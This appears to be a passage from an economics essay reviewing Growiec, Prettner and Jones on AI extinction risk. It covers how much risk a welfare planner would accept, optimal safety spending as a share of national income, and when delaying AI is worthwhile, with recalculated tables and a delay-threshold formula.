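Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would tolerate far less risk. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent and the curvature of utility is 1.5. The planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. (Their text gives 0.0028 per cent, but their table and formula give 0.28.) With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45 per cent.

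Growiec and Prettner's low figure depends on how far consumption starts above subsistence, the level at which their utility function gives life a value of zero. Their results match a starting level about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks like a sum in dollars rather than a realistic multiple. At that level, people are already so close to maximum utility that growth can hardly help them. In Jones's model with γ = 2, life has zero value at a seventh of current American consumption, so the multiple is 7. The next table shows Growiec and Prettner's example recalculated for other multiples.

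| Current consumption as a multiple of the zero-value level | Curvature 1 | Curvature 1.5 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 79% | 25% | 7.8% |

With a multiple of 7 and a curvature of 2, the two approaches nearly agree. Growiec and Prettner are right that greater curvature sharply reduces the acceptable risk. But their conclusion that a planner should accept almost no risk depends on the point at which life becomes worth living.

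In these results, if utility is logarithmic, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable immediate risk from 34 to 88 per cent. If utility has a curvature of 1.5, a lower discount rate instead reduces the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit of utility even without AI.

The discount rate matters even more if extinction comes later. With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept certain extinction 196 years after an AI takeover in return for the faster growth. At 0.2 per cent, extinction would have to be at least 3,567 years away, and with no discounting the planner would refuse the trade however distant the extinction.

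### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income. This figure counts only people alive today. Jones adds that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley have likewise argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on catastrophic risks without giving weight to future generations.

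The amount worth spending also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, there is a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending could remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent.

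Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the risk varied between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of income. In a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

Curvature and discounting matter much less in Jones's calculation than in the models of growth. He keeps both fixed, but his equation can be solved for other values. Changing the curvature from 1 to 3 lowers the best level of spending from 18 to 14 per cent of income. Raising the discount rate from 0 to 3 per cent a year lowers it from 17 to 14 per cent. The effects are small because he takes the value of a life directly from current policy instead of deriving it from the utility function.

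The estimate of the risk matters more. The next table uses his main case with other risks over the ten years.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best level of spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.38% | 5% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 10% | 40% |

Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk over ten years is about 0.24 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is higher, but it covers a much longer period, so it doesn't clearly justify spending on this scale. LeCun's estimate doesn't justify any. Most of the other estimates would support large sums if much of the risk fell within the decade and spending could reduce it as Jones assumes.

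### Whether to delay AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society either accepts the risk or gives up the technology, though Jones notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. Suppose life after a safe transition would be k times as good as it is now, and humanity has a chance s of surviving the transition if it happens today. Let b be the yearly extinction risk from other dangers that safe AI would end, and ρ the discount rate. When the yearly rates are small, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises s by more than about

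ρ(s − 1/k) + bs

The table shows this threshold in percentage points when s is 90 per cent and k is 10.

| Discount rate | No other dangers | Other dangers of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.01% | 0.008 | 0.098 |

At a low discount rate, a year of lost benefits hardly matters compared with the whole future, so even a small gain in safety justifies waiting. The main drawback of delay is exposure to other dangers. For someone who cares only about people alive today, the yearly death rate of about 1 per cent acts like a discount rate, because those who die miss the benefits. Waiting is then justified only if each year of delay improves safety by at least about 0.8 percentage points.

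Some critics claim that the standard case for delay rests on non-utilitarian assumptions. If AI systems took over and built a flourishing civilisation of their own, a utilitarian would have to count their welfare too. The takeover would be terrible for humans, but it wouldn't destroy all future value as an asteroid could. Growiec and Prettner's argument for safety is open to this criticism, since they explicitly measure welfare from a human point of view.

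The strength of the criticism depends on how good a future run by misaligned AI would be. If every failed transition led to a future 90 per cent as good as a successful one, then at a discount rate of 0.01 per cent, delay would have to reduce the chance of failure about 11 times as much to be worthwhile as it would if failure led to a future with no value. If the two futures were equally good, a utilitarian would have no reason to wait. But a utilitarian can reasonably expect the AI's future to be much worse, because the minds in it might feel nothing or might suffer. The criticism therefore shows that we can't assume a future without humans has no value, but it doesn't show that utilitarians should oppose delay.

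A delay also has to make the transition safer in practice. Growiec and Prettner describe AI development as a race in which no company or country can count on the others to stop, so one developer's pause might only hand the lead to another. They add that the decision may be made by a few political leaders and company heads, who may be much more willing than most people to gamble with extinction. Jones mentions two opposing economic arguments. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible, while Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that faster growth may shorten the time of perils.

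If ten years of coordinated delay and safety research would halve a 10 per cent extinction risk, the risk would fall by an average of half a percentage point per year of delay. In the table, this justifies the delay at a discount rate of 0.1 per cent, even with the other dangers included, but not at 1 per cent or for someone who counts only the people alive today.
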